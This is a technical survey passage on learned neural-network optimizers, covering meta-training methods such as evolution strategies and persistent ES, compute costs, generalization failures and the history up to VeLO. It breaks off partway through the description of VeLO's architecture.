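# Learned optimizers: what meta-training costs and how well the result generalizes

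## What a learned optimizer is and where its cost comes from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights little by little until the network does its task well. An optimizer is the rule that determines how far and in which direction each weight moves at each step. People designed nearly all the optimizers in common use, such as SGD, Adam and Muon. A learned optimizer serves the same purpose, but its formula contains numbers that a computer search sets by running many trial trainings and adjusting the formula based on the results.

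The search can take little compute or a great deal. The largest so far, in *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), used about 4,000 TPU-months, where a TPU-month is one of Google's TPU chips running for a month. Researchers run searches this large in the hope that one will yield a rule good for thousands of later training runs. The idea also interests people who reason from biology, since natural selection looks like an outer search that produced brains able to learn.

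### Three rules that people wrote

Training goes in steps. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures the loss $\ell$ (a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad) and works out the gradient $g$, which gives for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

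$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the one number the user has to choose.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. The first, $m$, averages recent gradients to reduce the noise from small batches. The second, $v$, averages their squares to measure how large the gradients usually are.

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

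The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and the second the last thousand or so. Because of the division, a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

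Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient matrix and orthogonalizes it. Any matrix factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $M$ acts along those directions. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) explains that orthogonalization sets every singular value to one and leaves the directions unchanged. The update therefore becomes $UV^\top$, in which weak directions in the gradient count as much as dominant ones.

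Factoring a large matrix at every training step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The procedure divides $M$ by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get $X_0$, and then applies the following line five times, with the coefficients that *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) writes out:

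$$X_{j+1} = 3.4445\,X_j - 4.7750\,(X_jX_j^\top)X_j + 2.0315\,(X_jX_j^\top)^2X_j$$

Each pass maps a singular value $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. After five passes, a singular value of 0.01 becomes about 0.70, which is close enough to 1 for this purpose, but a value of 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) treats this failure on very small singular values as the method's key limitation. According to *NorMuon* (2025), users typically apply Muon only to the weight matrices of hidden layers and use an optimizer such as Adam for biases and embeddings.

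### Putting a small network in place of the formula

All three rules have the form $\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t, \ldots)$, where the dots stand for whatever else the rule uses, such as running averages. For SGD, $U$ is $\alpha g_t$. In a learned optimizer, $U$ is a parameterized function $U(g_t, \ldots; \theta)$, usually a small neural network, whose weights $\theta$ are called the meta-parameters.

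Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, built a version with only 197 meta-parameters, and several later systems start from it. For each weight in the model, the network takes 39 inputs. These include the gradient, the weight's current value, three running averages of the gradient over different time spans, an average of its square, some averages over the rows and columns of the weight matrix, and eleven numbers that encode how many steps have passed. The network passes these inputs through layers of four units each and outputs two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. The step is $0.001\,d\,e^{0.001m}$.

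One rule can train models of any size because it uses the same 197 numbers in $\theta$ for every weight. The little network runs once per weight at each step, with different inputs each time, so a model with a billion weights needs a billion calls per step but no larger $\theta$ than a model with 100,000 weights. The rule also rescales its inputs, except the step count, so that their mean square across a weight matrix is one, which keeps them in a similar range for small and large models. The rule can therefore run on a large model, but it isn't guaranteed to work well there.

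There is no sharp line between learned and hand-designed optimizers. People also choose Adam's learning rate and averaging constants by trying out training runs, and Metz and colleagues see no formal difference between this tuning and meta-training. But learned optimizers have many more numbers to set, and random search, which works for a handful, does badly with hundreds. Some optimizers combine learned and hand-designed parts. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) passes the learned network's output through Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration and leaves the learning rate to the user.

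### The inner loop, the outer loop and the score

The search for good values of $\theta$ has two nested loops. The inner loop is one ordinary training run, in which the optimizer updates the weights $\phi$ of some model. The number of steps in this run, $N$, is called the horizon. The outer loop, or meta-training, runs many inner loops and changes $\theta$ based on their results.

Each inner loop needs a task, which consists of a model architecture, a way to initialize its weights, data and a loss function. The outer loop draws tasks from the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which can be very modest. For example, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses four image-classification datasets at 8 × 8 pixels and a network with a single layer of 32 units.

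The outer loop also needs a score to minimize, the meta-loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta;\tau)\big], \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell_t(\phi_t) \quad\text{or}\quad L = \ell_N(\phi_N)$$

The first version of $L$ is the average training loss over the run, which rewards a fast early drop. The second is the loss at the end. When the VeLO team targeted the final loss, their optimizer produced models with lower losses at the end, but it can also let the loss plateau, or even increase it, in the middle of a run.

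### Why the outer loop avoids ordinary gradients

The obvious way to improve $\theta$ is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which applies the chain rule backwards from the score to the numbers that produced it. For a learned optimizer, this means backpropagating through an entire training run. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) describes computing each meta-gradient (the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to $\theta$) by initializing a model, training it, backpropagating through the whole optimization, and averaging over 32 such runs.

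The gradients used in meta-training can explode, which is a bigger problem than the computation it requires. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) analyze the simplest possible learned optimizer, SGD with a learned learning rate $\theta$. On a one-dimensional loss with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the effect of any earlier change by $1-\theta h$, so the derivative of the final loss contains long products of these factors. If the factor has an absolute value of 1.1, a hundred steps multiply the size of the effect by almost 14,000.

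Their toy example runs SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) from a fixed starting point on a loss curve with two valleys. With low momentum, the run settles in the first valley; with slightly more, it crosses the hump into the second, deeper one. Plotted against momentum, the final loss drops almost vertically at the value where the outcome changes. Longer runs make the plot more jagged. Real networks behave similarly. The same paper trains a small one with Adam for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, and the runs start together but end in drastically different places. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) reports the same roughness for a learned optimizer over longer unrolls (an unroll is the stretch of inner steps simulated for one estimate), even with every source of randomness removed.

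Evolution strategies, or ES, sidestep backpropagation through the run. Draw a random vector $\epsilon$, as long as $\theta$, from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Train one copy of the model with the rule $\theta + \epsilon$ and a second with $\theta - \epsilon$, and compare the scores. If the first copy did better, $\theta$ should move towards $\epsilon$, and otherwise away from it. With $P$ such pairs the estimate of the meta-gradient is

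$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i) - L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

The plus-and-minus pairing makes the estimate "antithetic". Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share, mainly the general level of the loss, which would otherwise add a lot of noise.

On average, this formula gives the gradient of a blurred meta-loss, $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[L(\theta+\epsilon)]$ (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021, *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*). Blurring smooths the cliffs in the meta-loss. Suppose the meta-loss jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of a single meta-parameter. Its derivative is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at it, so it gives no direction. The blurred version rises smoothly over a width of a few $\sigma$. Its maximum slope is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$,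 or about 40 when $\sigma = 0.01$, which is steep but still something an optimizer can follow. *Gradients are Not All You Need* also uses $\sigma = 0.01$ to blur its jagged meta-loss, and the resulting surface has low curvature.

ES also stores no history of the inner run, and the copies can train on separate machines. But it is noisy, and like other black-box searches of this kind, it scales poorly with the number of parameters it sets, which is another reason to keep $\theta$ small.

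### Short unrolls

A full ES estimate requires training every copy to the end of its run before each update to $\theta$. Truncation instead cuts the run into segments of perhaps 20 or 50 steps and updates $\theta$ after each segment. Updates are then far more frequent, but plain truncation is biased because a 20-step window misses any benefit that a step produces a thousand steps later. In 2018 experiments by Metz and colleagues, the outer loop tuned only Adam's learning rate, starting close to the best value. Severe truncation lowered the learning rate, moving it away from that value, and made the meta-loss worse.

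Vicol and colleagues remove most of this bias with persistent evolution strategies, or PES. Each copy of the model continues from where its last segment ended, with a new perturbation, and the estimator multiplies the segment's loss by the *sum* of all the perturbations applied to that copy since the start of its run. The estimate therefore still accounts for an early perturbation's effect on much later losses, while each segment takes only as much compute as a short unroll. Some bias remains because $\theta$ changes during the inner run, so the model's current state depends partly on older versions of the rule. Small outer steps limit this effect. Most low-compute meta-training in recent years relies on PES, while VeLO used full unrolls.

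### The bill for meta-training

The cost follows from counting. One inner step costs $c$, which covers the model's forward and backward pass and the rule's own arithmetic. An unroll of $K$ steps costs $Kc$. The outer loop needs one unroll for each perturbed copy, several copies for each task and several tasks for each outer step, so

$$C_{\text{meta}} = \text{outer steps} \times \text{tasks per outer step} \times \text{perturbed copies per task} \times K \times c$$

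With full unrolls $K$ equals the horizon $N$.

The settings in *Practical tradeoffs* give an example of ordinary size. In one set of experiments the outer loop takes 100,000 steps. Each step averages over 4 chips with 8 tasks apiece, so 32 tasks, and the unrolls are 20 steps long within a horizon of 2,000. With one antithetic pair per task, that makes

$$100{,}000 \times 32 \times 2 \times 20 = 128 \text{ million inner steps,}$$

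as many as 64,000 complete training runs. Full unrolls with everything else unchanged would multiply the bill by a hundred, to 12.8 billion inner steps, although a full-unroll search might get by with fewer outer steps.

We can estimate $c$ for one of the models, a small image classifier with about 118,000 weights and batches of 128 images. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per image), the forward and backward pass takes about 91 million operations. The learned rule, at some 380 operations per weight, adds about 45 million. The whole search then comes to roughly $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which a chip sustaining ten trillion a second would finish in half an hour. The actual experiments took two to four days each, roughly 100 to 200 times as long, because tiny models leave a fast chip idle most of the time. Huang and colleagues report that processor overhead and data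 movement limit the speed of their own meta-training, so a cheaper GPU takes about as long as an H100. Chip-hours can therefore be a poor guide to how much arithmetic a search requires.

Published compute figures also tend to cover only one successful search. Huang and colleagues report 100,000 outer steps at 0.116 seconds each for their simplest baseline, or 3 hours 14 minutes on one GPU. But they also tried three outer learning rates and swept two settings of their new method over nine values each. For one comparison, *Practical tradeoffs* reports the best of 15 searches per optimizer and task (five learning rates, three random seeds). This isn't improper, but it means that finding a good learned optimizer takes some multiple of the reported compute.

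### What the rule costs afterwards

Meta-training is a one-time cost. The learned rule brings a second cost to every later training run, because evaluating a small network for each weight takes more time than SGD's single multiplication. Metz and colleagues timed their 197-parameter rule against SGD on one TPU chip of an older generation:

| Model and batch size | Weights | SGD step | Learned step | Extra time | Ratio |
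|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 128 images | 11.7M | 159 ms | 180 ms | 21 ms | 1.13 |
| ResNet50, 32 images | 25.6M | 99.5 ms | 137.9 ms | 38.4 ms | 1.39 |
| Transformer, 16 sequences of 256 | 43.1M | 91.2 ms | 132.4 ms | 41.2 ms | 1.45 |
| Transformer, 2 sequences of 512 | 43.1M | 29.7 ms | 70.9 ms | 41.2 ms | 2.39 |

The extra time is 41.2 milliseconds in both transformer rows because the optimizer's work depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of data passing through them. The ratio looks bad in the last row only because the batch is so small. Large training runs use large batches, so their relative overhead is tolerable.

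Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way. Adam stores two extra numbers per weight, so it needs three times the memory of the weights alone. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2 needs about five times. For a model with 1.3 billion weights at four bytes each, Celo2 would need about 26 gigabytes and Adam 15.6. They also measure a running time 1.3 times as long, which they attribute to the Newton–Schulz step rather than the learned network.

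### How far one rule reaches

Meta-generalization is how well a learned optimizer works on training runs unlike those in its meta-training. Runs can differ in several ways, and an optimizer's success with one kind of difference is only weak evidence that it will handle the others.

The most obvious change is in the kind of task. The data may change from images to text, or the architecture from a plain network to a transformer. *Practical tradeoffs* meta-trained optimizers on a single small task and tried them on four others, with generally poor results. Early in meta-training, the learned optimizer improved on both its own task and an unfamiliar one, and at that stage it beat hand-designed optimizers on both. Later it kept improving on its own task but got worse on the unfamiliar one. The team calls this meta-overfitting and found that it can also affect Adam-style optimizers tuned heavily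 on one task.

Width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers) can be varied separately, but tests often change both at once, along with the task. Moudgil and colleagues did this when they went from 8 × 8 images to a language model with 24 layers of width 2,048. Success there is impressive, but it would have been hard to tell which change had caused a failure. Huang and colleagues concede that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones do.

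Small errors in a learned optimizer's updates accumulate over a training run, and real runs are much longer than those typically used in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues draw their meta-training run lengths from between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so half the runs are shorter than about 450 steps. Celo2's longest image-classification test lasts 50,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training maximum. Huang and colleagues draw the unroll lengths for their own method evenly from the same range, but most of their unrolls resume from a state saved in an earlier one, so some inner runs get well past 2,000 steps. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) goes from 160 steps in meta-training to 100,000 in testing, 625 times as many.

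Batch size determines how noisy the gradients are, so a rule that averages gradients over the right number of steps for batches of 128 may average over too many or too few for batches of 2,000.

Changing more of these axes at once doesn't always make transfer worse. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) reports optimizers that transferred well when both the dataset and the architecture changed, but poorly when only the dataset changed. The paper calls this perplexing. The amount of tuning an optimizer gets on a new task also matters. VeLO runs with no tuning, whereas Celo2's results come from the best of seven learning rates on most new tasks.

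Meta-generalization affects how widely the compute used for meta-training can be amortized, or spread across later training runs. A search that takes 1,000 GPU-hours to find an update rule adds 1,000 GPU-hours to the first training run if nobody uses the rule again, but only one per run if a thousand runs use it. The search saves compute overall only if those thousand runs together save more than 1,000 GPU-hours, after subtracting the extra time the rule's slower steps take. The VeLO team considered meta-training on a single task but judged it too expensive for most purposes, however good the resulting optimizer, so they spread the compute over a wide distribution of tasks. If a rule works only on small image classifiers, its meta-training compute can be spread only over those classifiers, which take little compute to train anyway.

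## 1990s to 2021: the first learned optimizers and why they did not transfer

Some of the earliest learned update rules came from work on models of the brain. Bengio and Cloutier (1991) treated the rule by which a synapse (a connection between two neurons) changes its strength as a function with adjustable parameters. The function took only inputs available at the synapse, and many neurons shared it. To set the parameters, the group tried gradient descent, genetic algorithms and later simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, count 7 parameters in one version of the 1992 rule and 16 in another.

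The test problems, a circuit for conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* and some Boolean functions, were tiny. But the group was already working on a theory of when a rule tuned on some tasks would also learn new ones. People still had to choose the form of the rule by hand. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994) searched over the formula itself, an approach that later work continued.

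### One LSTM, copied to every weight

In 2000 Runarsson and Jonsson replaced the simple function with a neural network. A year later Younger, Hochreiter and their colleagues fed the backpropagated signal from one network into a second network that learned how to use it. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, took this approach to larger networks. Their update rule is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory $h$ from one step to the next:

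$$(u_t,\; h_{t+1}) = m(g_t, h_t; \theta), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + u_t$$

The LSTM is "coordinate-wise", meaning it handles each weight of the model separately. Every weight has its own memory, but all of them share the same $\theta$. With two layers of 20 units, $\theta$ has about 5,000 numbers. The memory lets the rule build up something like momentum from past gradients, but it is large. Each layer keeps two vectors of 20 numbers, so the optimizer stores 80 numbers for every weight, while Adam stores two.

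The main meta-training task was to train a network with one hidden layer of 20 units (about 16,000 weights) to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each inner run lasted 100 steps, and the meta-loss was the sum of the training losses at all 100. The group summed the losses because they backpropagated through 20 steps at a time. If only the final loss counted, the first 80 steps would contribute nothing to the meta-gradient.

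On this task the LSTM clearly beat SGD, Adam, RMSprop (roughly Adam without averaging the gradients) and Nesterov's accelerated gradient (a form of momentum), even though the group had tuned each competitor's learning rate. It stayed ahead when the group extended the run to 200 steps, used 40 hidden units, or added a second hidden layer. Another LSTM learned to repaint photographs in the style of a painting by optimizing their pixels. The group meta-trained it on a single style at 64 × 64 pixels, and it still did very well with a new style at 128 × 128, which has four times as many pixels.

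The optimizer failed when the hidden units were changed from sigmoids, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve, to ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. The data and network size stayed the same.

Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, reproduced the LSTM optimizer and measured its failure. They report the loss after 100 steps on the digit network with four kinds of hidden unit, comparing the LSTM with tuned Adam and their own optimizer, RNNprop. Both learned optimizers were meta-trained only on networks with sigmoid units.

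| Optimizer | Sigmoid | ReLU | ELU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of 2016 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 13.51 | 0.50 |
| RNNprop | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Adam | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The LSTM was the best of the three with sigmoid units and the worst with every other kind. In longer runs on the task it was trained on, its loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and began to rise steeply.

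### Two attempts at repair in 2017

Lv and colleagues thought the LSTM had memorized the right step size for its task. A simple example shows how this can make training diverge on a different task. For a single weight $\phi$, the loss $\lambda\phi^2$ has gradient $2\lambda\phi$. If every meta-training task has $\lambda = 1$, the best rule is to subtract half the gradient, which reaches the minimum in one step. On a task with $\lambda = 3$, the same rule subtracts $3\phi$ and moves the weight to $-2\phi$. The weight doubles in size at every step, so the run diverges.

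The remedy used to train RNNprop, Random Scaling, multiplies each weight of the training task by its own random factor, between about 0.05 and 20, and draws new factors for every inner run. No single step size works for all of these tasks, so the optimizer has to set the step size based on the gradients. RNNprop also receives gradients divided by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, as in Adam, and can't move a weight by more than 0.1 in one step. Of these changes, Random Scaling helped the most in control experiments.

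Lv and colleagues still meta-trained RNNprop on 100-step runs of one network for classifying digits. It matched tuned hand-designed optimizers for 2,000 steps. By 10,000 steps they had reached a lower loss, though RNNprop was still improving. Tuning mattered, since Adam won only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01. On three small convolutional networks, RNNprop came first once and lost twice to the best hand-designed optimizer. The changes in RNNprop fixed the collapse, but the resulting optimizer was only about as good as Adam on small networks and was worse in long runs.

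Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, changed the task distribution instead. They used small artificial problems and no neural networks. Each problem had some difficulty that occurs in real training: narrow curved valleys, noisy gradients, gradients that are mostly zero, or weights on very different scales. Inner runs varied in length and, by the paper's settings, averaged about 12,750 steps, compared with 100 for the other two groups.

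They also reduced the computation needed to run the optimizer. A recurrent network with only 10 units handles each weight, a larger one coordinates the weights within each layer's matrix, and a third coordinates the layers. Because a model has far more weights than layers, the network for each weight still accounts for most of the optimizer's own computation, so they kept it small.

Meta-training took at least 40 million outer steps on 1,000 workers. Unrolls averaged 250 steps, which makes at least 10 billion inner steps, roughly 80 times the 128 million in the *Practical tradeoffs* setup. Each inner step took very little compute, though, because the problems were small.

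The optimizer then trained small networks on MNIST about as well as Adam, RMSprop and SGD with momentum, each with a tuned learning rate. This was real transfer, since nothing in meta-training looked like an image classifier. On ImageNet, it stayed close to well-tuned optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps of training Inception V3 and ResNet V2, two large image classifiers of the time. It then stopped making progress, and the loss of Inception V3 settled at about 6.5. Guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so if the 6.5 is an ordinary classification loss, the network did little better than chance. Wichrowska and colleagues left the problem to future work.

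### Why the gradient explodes in a long unroll

Both 2017 groups computed meta-gradients by backpropagating through pieces of the inner run. Longer pieces would have let the meta-gradient account for more of the run, but they can also make it explode, as happens for SGD on a single weight. With many weights, the factors multiplied along the run are matrices.

Let $s_t$ stand for everything that changes during training, the model's weights together with the optimizer's memory, so that one step is $s_t = F(s_{t-1}; \theta)$. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial s_t / \partial s_{t-1}$ is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change before step $t$ on the state after it. A change in $\theta$ acts at every step $k$, and its effect then passes through all the later steps:

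$$\frac{d\ell_N}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell_N}{\partial s_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} J_N J_{N-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{\text{step } k}$$

Now take SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 on a model with two weights, where the loss has curvature 5 along the first weight and 22 along the second. Each step multiplies a small change in the first by $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and a small change in the second by $1 - 0.1 \times 22 = -1.2$. If the curvatures stay put, the product of the Jacobians is

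$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix}^{20} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.000001 & 0 \\ 0 & 38 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix}^{100} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 10^{-30} & 0 \\ 0 & 83{,}000{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

After 20 steps, the meta-gradient is lopsided but perhaps usable. After 100 steps, an early step's influence through the first weight has vanished, and its influence through the second dominates the sum.

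If the curvature were constant, the second weight would diverge and the loss would visibly grow. In a real network the curvature varies, so a weight can bounce around in a steep region for a long time while the loss looks normal and the product of the Jacobians keeps growing. According to *Gradients are Not All You Need*, the product behaves well if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobians (0.5 and −1.2 in the example) have magnitude below one. If some are larger, the run can diverge or become chaotic.

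The 2016 LSTM partly avoided the problem because Andrychowicz and colleagues ignored second derivatives to save computation. They treated later gradients as if earlier updates did not affect them, which replaces both 0.5 and −1.2 in the example with 1. Curvature can then no longer make the meta-gradient explode, but the meta-gradient also leaves out curvature's effect on the run, which an optimizer needs to take into account. Wichrowska and colleagues put the second derivatives back in.

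In 2018 Metz and colleagues addressed the exploding gradients directly by combining two estimates of the gradient of the blurred meta-loss. One comes from backpropagation through runs with perturbed meta-parameters. The other comes from evolution strategies, which compares only the scores of whole unrolls and so never forms the product of Jacobians. The method continually shifts weight to whichever estimate is less noisy. The resulting optimizer trained convolutional networks faster in wall-clock time than tuned hand-designed optimizers and reached a lower test loss. However, it had been meta-trained for the specific task on which it outperformed them.

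### Why a short unroll favors small steps

Cutting the run into short pieces keeps the product of Jacobians small, but it changes which optimizer scores best. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short horizons consistently favor small learning rates. They analyzed this bias on a noisy quadratic loss, and a version with two weights is enough to show its cause.

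Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$. The weight $x$ starts at its best value, 0, but its gradient carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weight $y$ starts at 10, has no noise, and needs to travel to 0 along a very gentle slope. The starting loss is 0.5. A large learning rate moves $y$ faster and also makes $x$ jitter more. These are the expected losses for two learning rates:

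| Learning rate | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.09 |

The jitter in $x$ reaches its full size within a few dozen steps, while the progress in $y$ takes hundreds. A 20-step score therefore reflects nearly all the harm of the larger learning rate and very little of its benefit. An outer loop that minimizes this score will select 0.01 and end the long run with more than four times the loss that the larger rate would give. On standard image datasets, Wu and colleagues found that meta-optimization selected learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even with horizons of 100 steps.

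This bias is separate from the problem Lv and colleagues had met with RNNprop. Meta-training had never scored RNNprop past step 100, so it had not shaped the optimizer's behavior at step 5,000. An outer loop can fix that by continuing each inner run through many short segments. But if it computes each update to $\theta$ from one segment alone, it will still favor steps that do well over the next 20 steps.

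### How persistent evolution strategies recover the missing term

Suppose an inner run has two segments with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, and the meta-loss is their sum. Write $\theta_1$ for the meta-parameters during the first segment and $\theta_2$ for those during the second. The two are equal, but separate labels make it possible to track where each influence comes from:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \theta_2} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \theta_1}$$

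The last term is the effect of the first segment's updates on the second segment's loss. Truncated ES omits it because it draws a new perturbation of $\theta$ in each segment and compares only the losses within that segment. If $\theta$ is a learning rate and the three terms are 1, 1 and −3, truncated ES estimates the derivative as 2, and the outer loop lowers the learning rate. The true derivative is −1, so the outer loop should raise the learning rate.

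PES gets the missing term from information that the copies of the model already carry. Each copy enters the second segment with weights that its first perturbation, $\epsilon_1$, helped to produce. If copies with a positive $\epsilon_1$ tend to have a lower $L_2$, the product $\epsilon_1 L_2$ will be negative on average, and that average measures the third term. This is why PES multiplies $L_2$ by the running sum $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, and not by $\epsilon_2$ alone. For a run with any number of segments the estimate is an average over copies of

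$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t (\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \cdots + \epsilon_t)\, L_t$$

The formula omits perturbations after segment $t$ because they can't affect $L_t$, so their contribution would average to zero. The outer loop can therefore update $\theta$ after every segment, without waiting for the run to end.

Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the blurred meta-loss as long as $\theta$ stays fixed during the run. The method's only extra storage is one running sum of perturbations per copy, but this sum makes the estimate noisier. In a run of 2,000 steps with 20-step segments, the last sum contains 100 independent perturbations and is typically ten times as large as a single one, so it amplifies random variation in the loss.

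### Six thousand tasks and 5,000 CPU-years

By 2020 Metz and colleagues had an early version of PES and access to many processors at Google. They assembled about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, small language models, generative models and simple test functions, with varying architectures, datasets and batch sizes. Every task had to take less than 100 milliseconds per step. Their optimizer had an LSTM for each weight matrix and a small feedforward network for each weight. It also received the loss on held-out validation data every ten steps, so it could detect overfitting.

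Meta-training began with plain evolution strategies (ES) on unrolls of 240 to 360 steps, taken from inner training runs of up to 10,000 steps. When progress stalled, the team picked promising candidates by hand and continued with persistent evolution strategies (PES). Gradually lengthening the unrolls to 10,000 steps instead worked about equally well but took twice as long. Meta-training used about 60,000 CPU cores for a month, or 5,000 CPU-years, and on the order of 200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

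They tested the learned optimizer on 100 held-out tasks from the same distribution as the meta-training tasks. The scores below are losses rescaled using the starting loss and a baseline's best loss, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, one learning rate for all tasks | 1 | 0.262 | 0.093 |
| Adam, learning rate tuned for each task | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
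| NAdamW (an Adam variant), best from a ready-made list | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| NAdamW, best from a longer list | 100 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Adam, eight settings tuned for each task | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.029 |

On the median task, one run of the learned optimizer matched the best of 1,000 runs of Adam. Its mean result was much worse, at four times the median, and ten settings from a ready-made list were enough to beat it. This gap suggests that the optimizer did very badly on a minority of tasks, even though all of them came from the distribution it had been built for.

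Meta-training on larger random subsets of the tasks gave better and more consistent results on held-out tasks. Outside the meta-training distribution, results were mixed. The optimizer roughly matched tuned Adam and momentum on a 14-layer residual network for small images, and did slightly worse than they did on a 35-layer one for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. In both comparisons the team tuned only the baselines' learning rates, and it acknowledges that better schedules would have made the baselines stronger. When the team varied the width and batch size of simple networks, the optimizer still worked at some values beyond the meta-training range, but on one of the two datasets it diverged at values further out. It also needed more than five times as much storage per weight as Adam.

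In the most striking test, the team used the finished learned optimizer to train new copies of itself from randomly initialized meta-parameters. The learned optimizer replaced Adam in the outer loop, turning meta-gradient estimates into changes to $\theta$. For 10,000 outer steps, the new copies improved about as fast as copies trained with Adam. This is surprisingly good transfer, because no task in the distribution resembled training an optimizer.

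The self-training result was more limited than "an optimizer that trains itself" might suggest. The inner runs and ES estimates, which make up nearly all of the compute, did not change. The learned optimizer made no progress until the team added the gradient clipping (a cap on each entry of the meta-gradient) that they had used with Adam. The copies it trained got worse soon after 10,000 outer steps, the length of the longest run in its own meta-training. The 2016 LSTM, which took far less compute to meta-train, had failed at about four times its training horizon.

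Metz and colleagues hoped that later optimizers would be trained once and used everywhere. For VeLO in 2022, they increased the number of tasks about a thousandfold and the compute about a hundredfold, and went back to simulating whole training runs.

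## 2022: how VeLO was trained and what 4,000 TPU-months amounts to

VeLO kept the two-level design of the 2020 optimizer, with a tiny network for each weight and a larger one above it for each weight tensor (a block of weights such as one layer's matrix or its biases). Metz and colleagues had found that the tiny network alone was too small to do well on many tasks at once.

### One network that sets the weights of another

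The upper network is an LSTM with 512 units. Each tensor gets its own copy with its own memory, but all copies share the same meta-parameters. The lower network, like the 197-parameter rule, has only four units in each hidden layer.

In the learned optimizers of 2017 and 2020, the upper network passed its results down as extra inputs. These made the lower network slower, and a network with so few units could make little use of them. In VeLO the upper network sets the lower network's weights. VeLO holds a bank of weight sets $W_1, \ldots, W_K$ for the lower network, all of them found by meta-training. At every training step the LSTM outputs mixing coefficients $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ for its tensor, and the lower network runs with the weights

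$$W = 100\,(c_1 W_1 + c_2 W_2 + \cdots + c_K W_K)$$

A bias vector and a large weight matrix can therefore follow different update rules, and each rule can change during the run, while the computation per weight stays the same.

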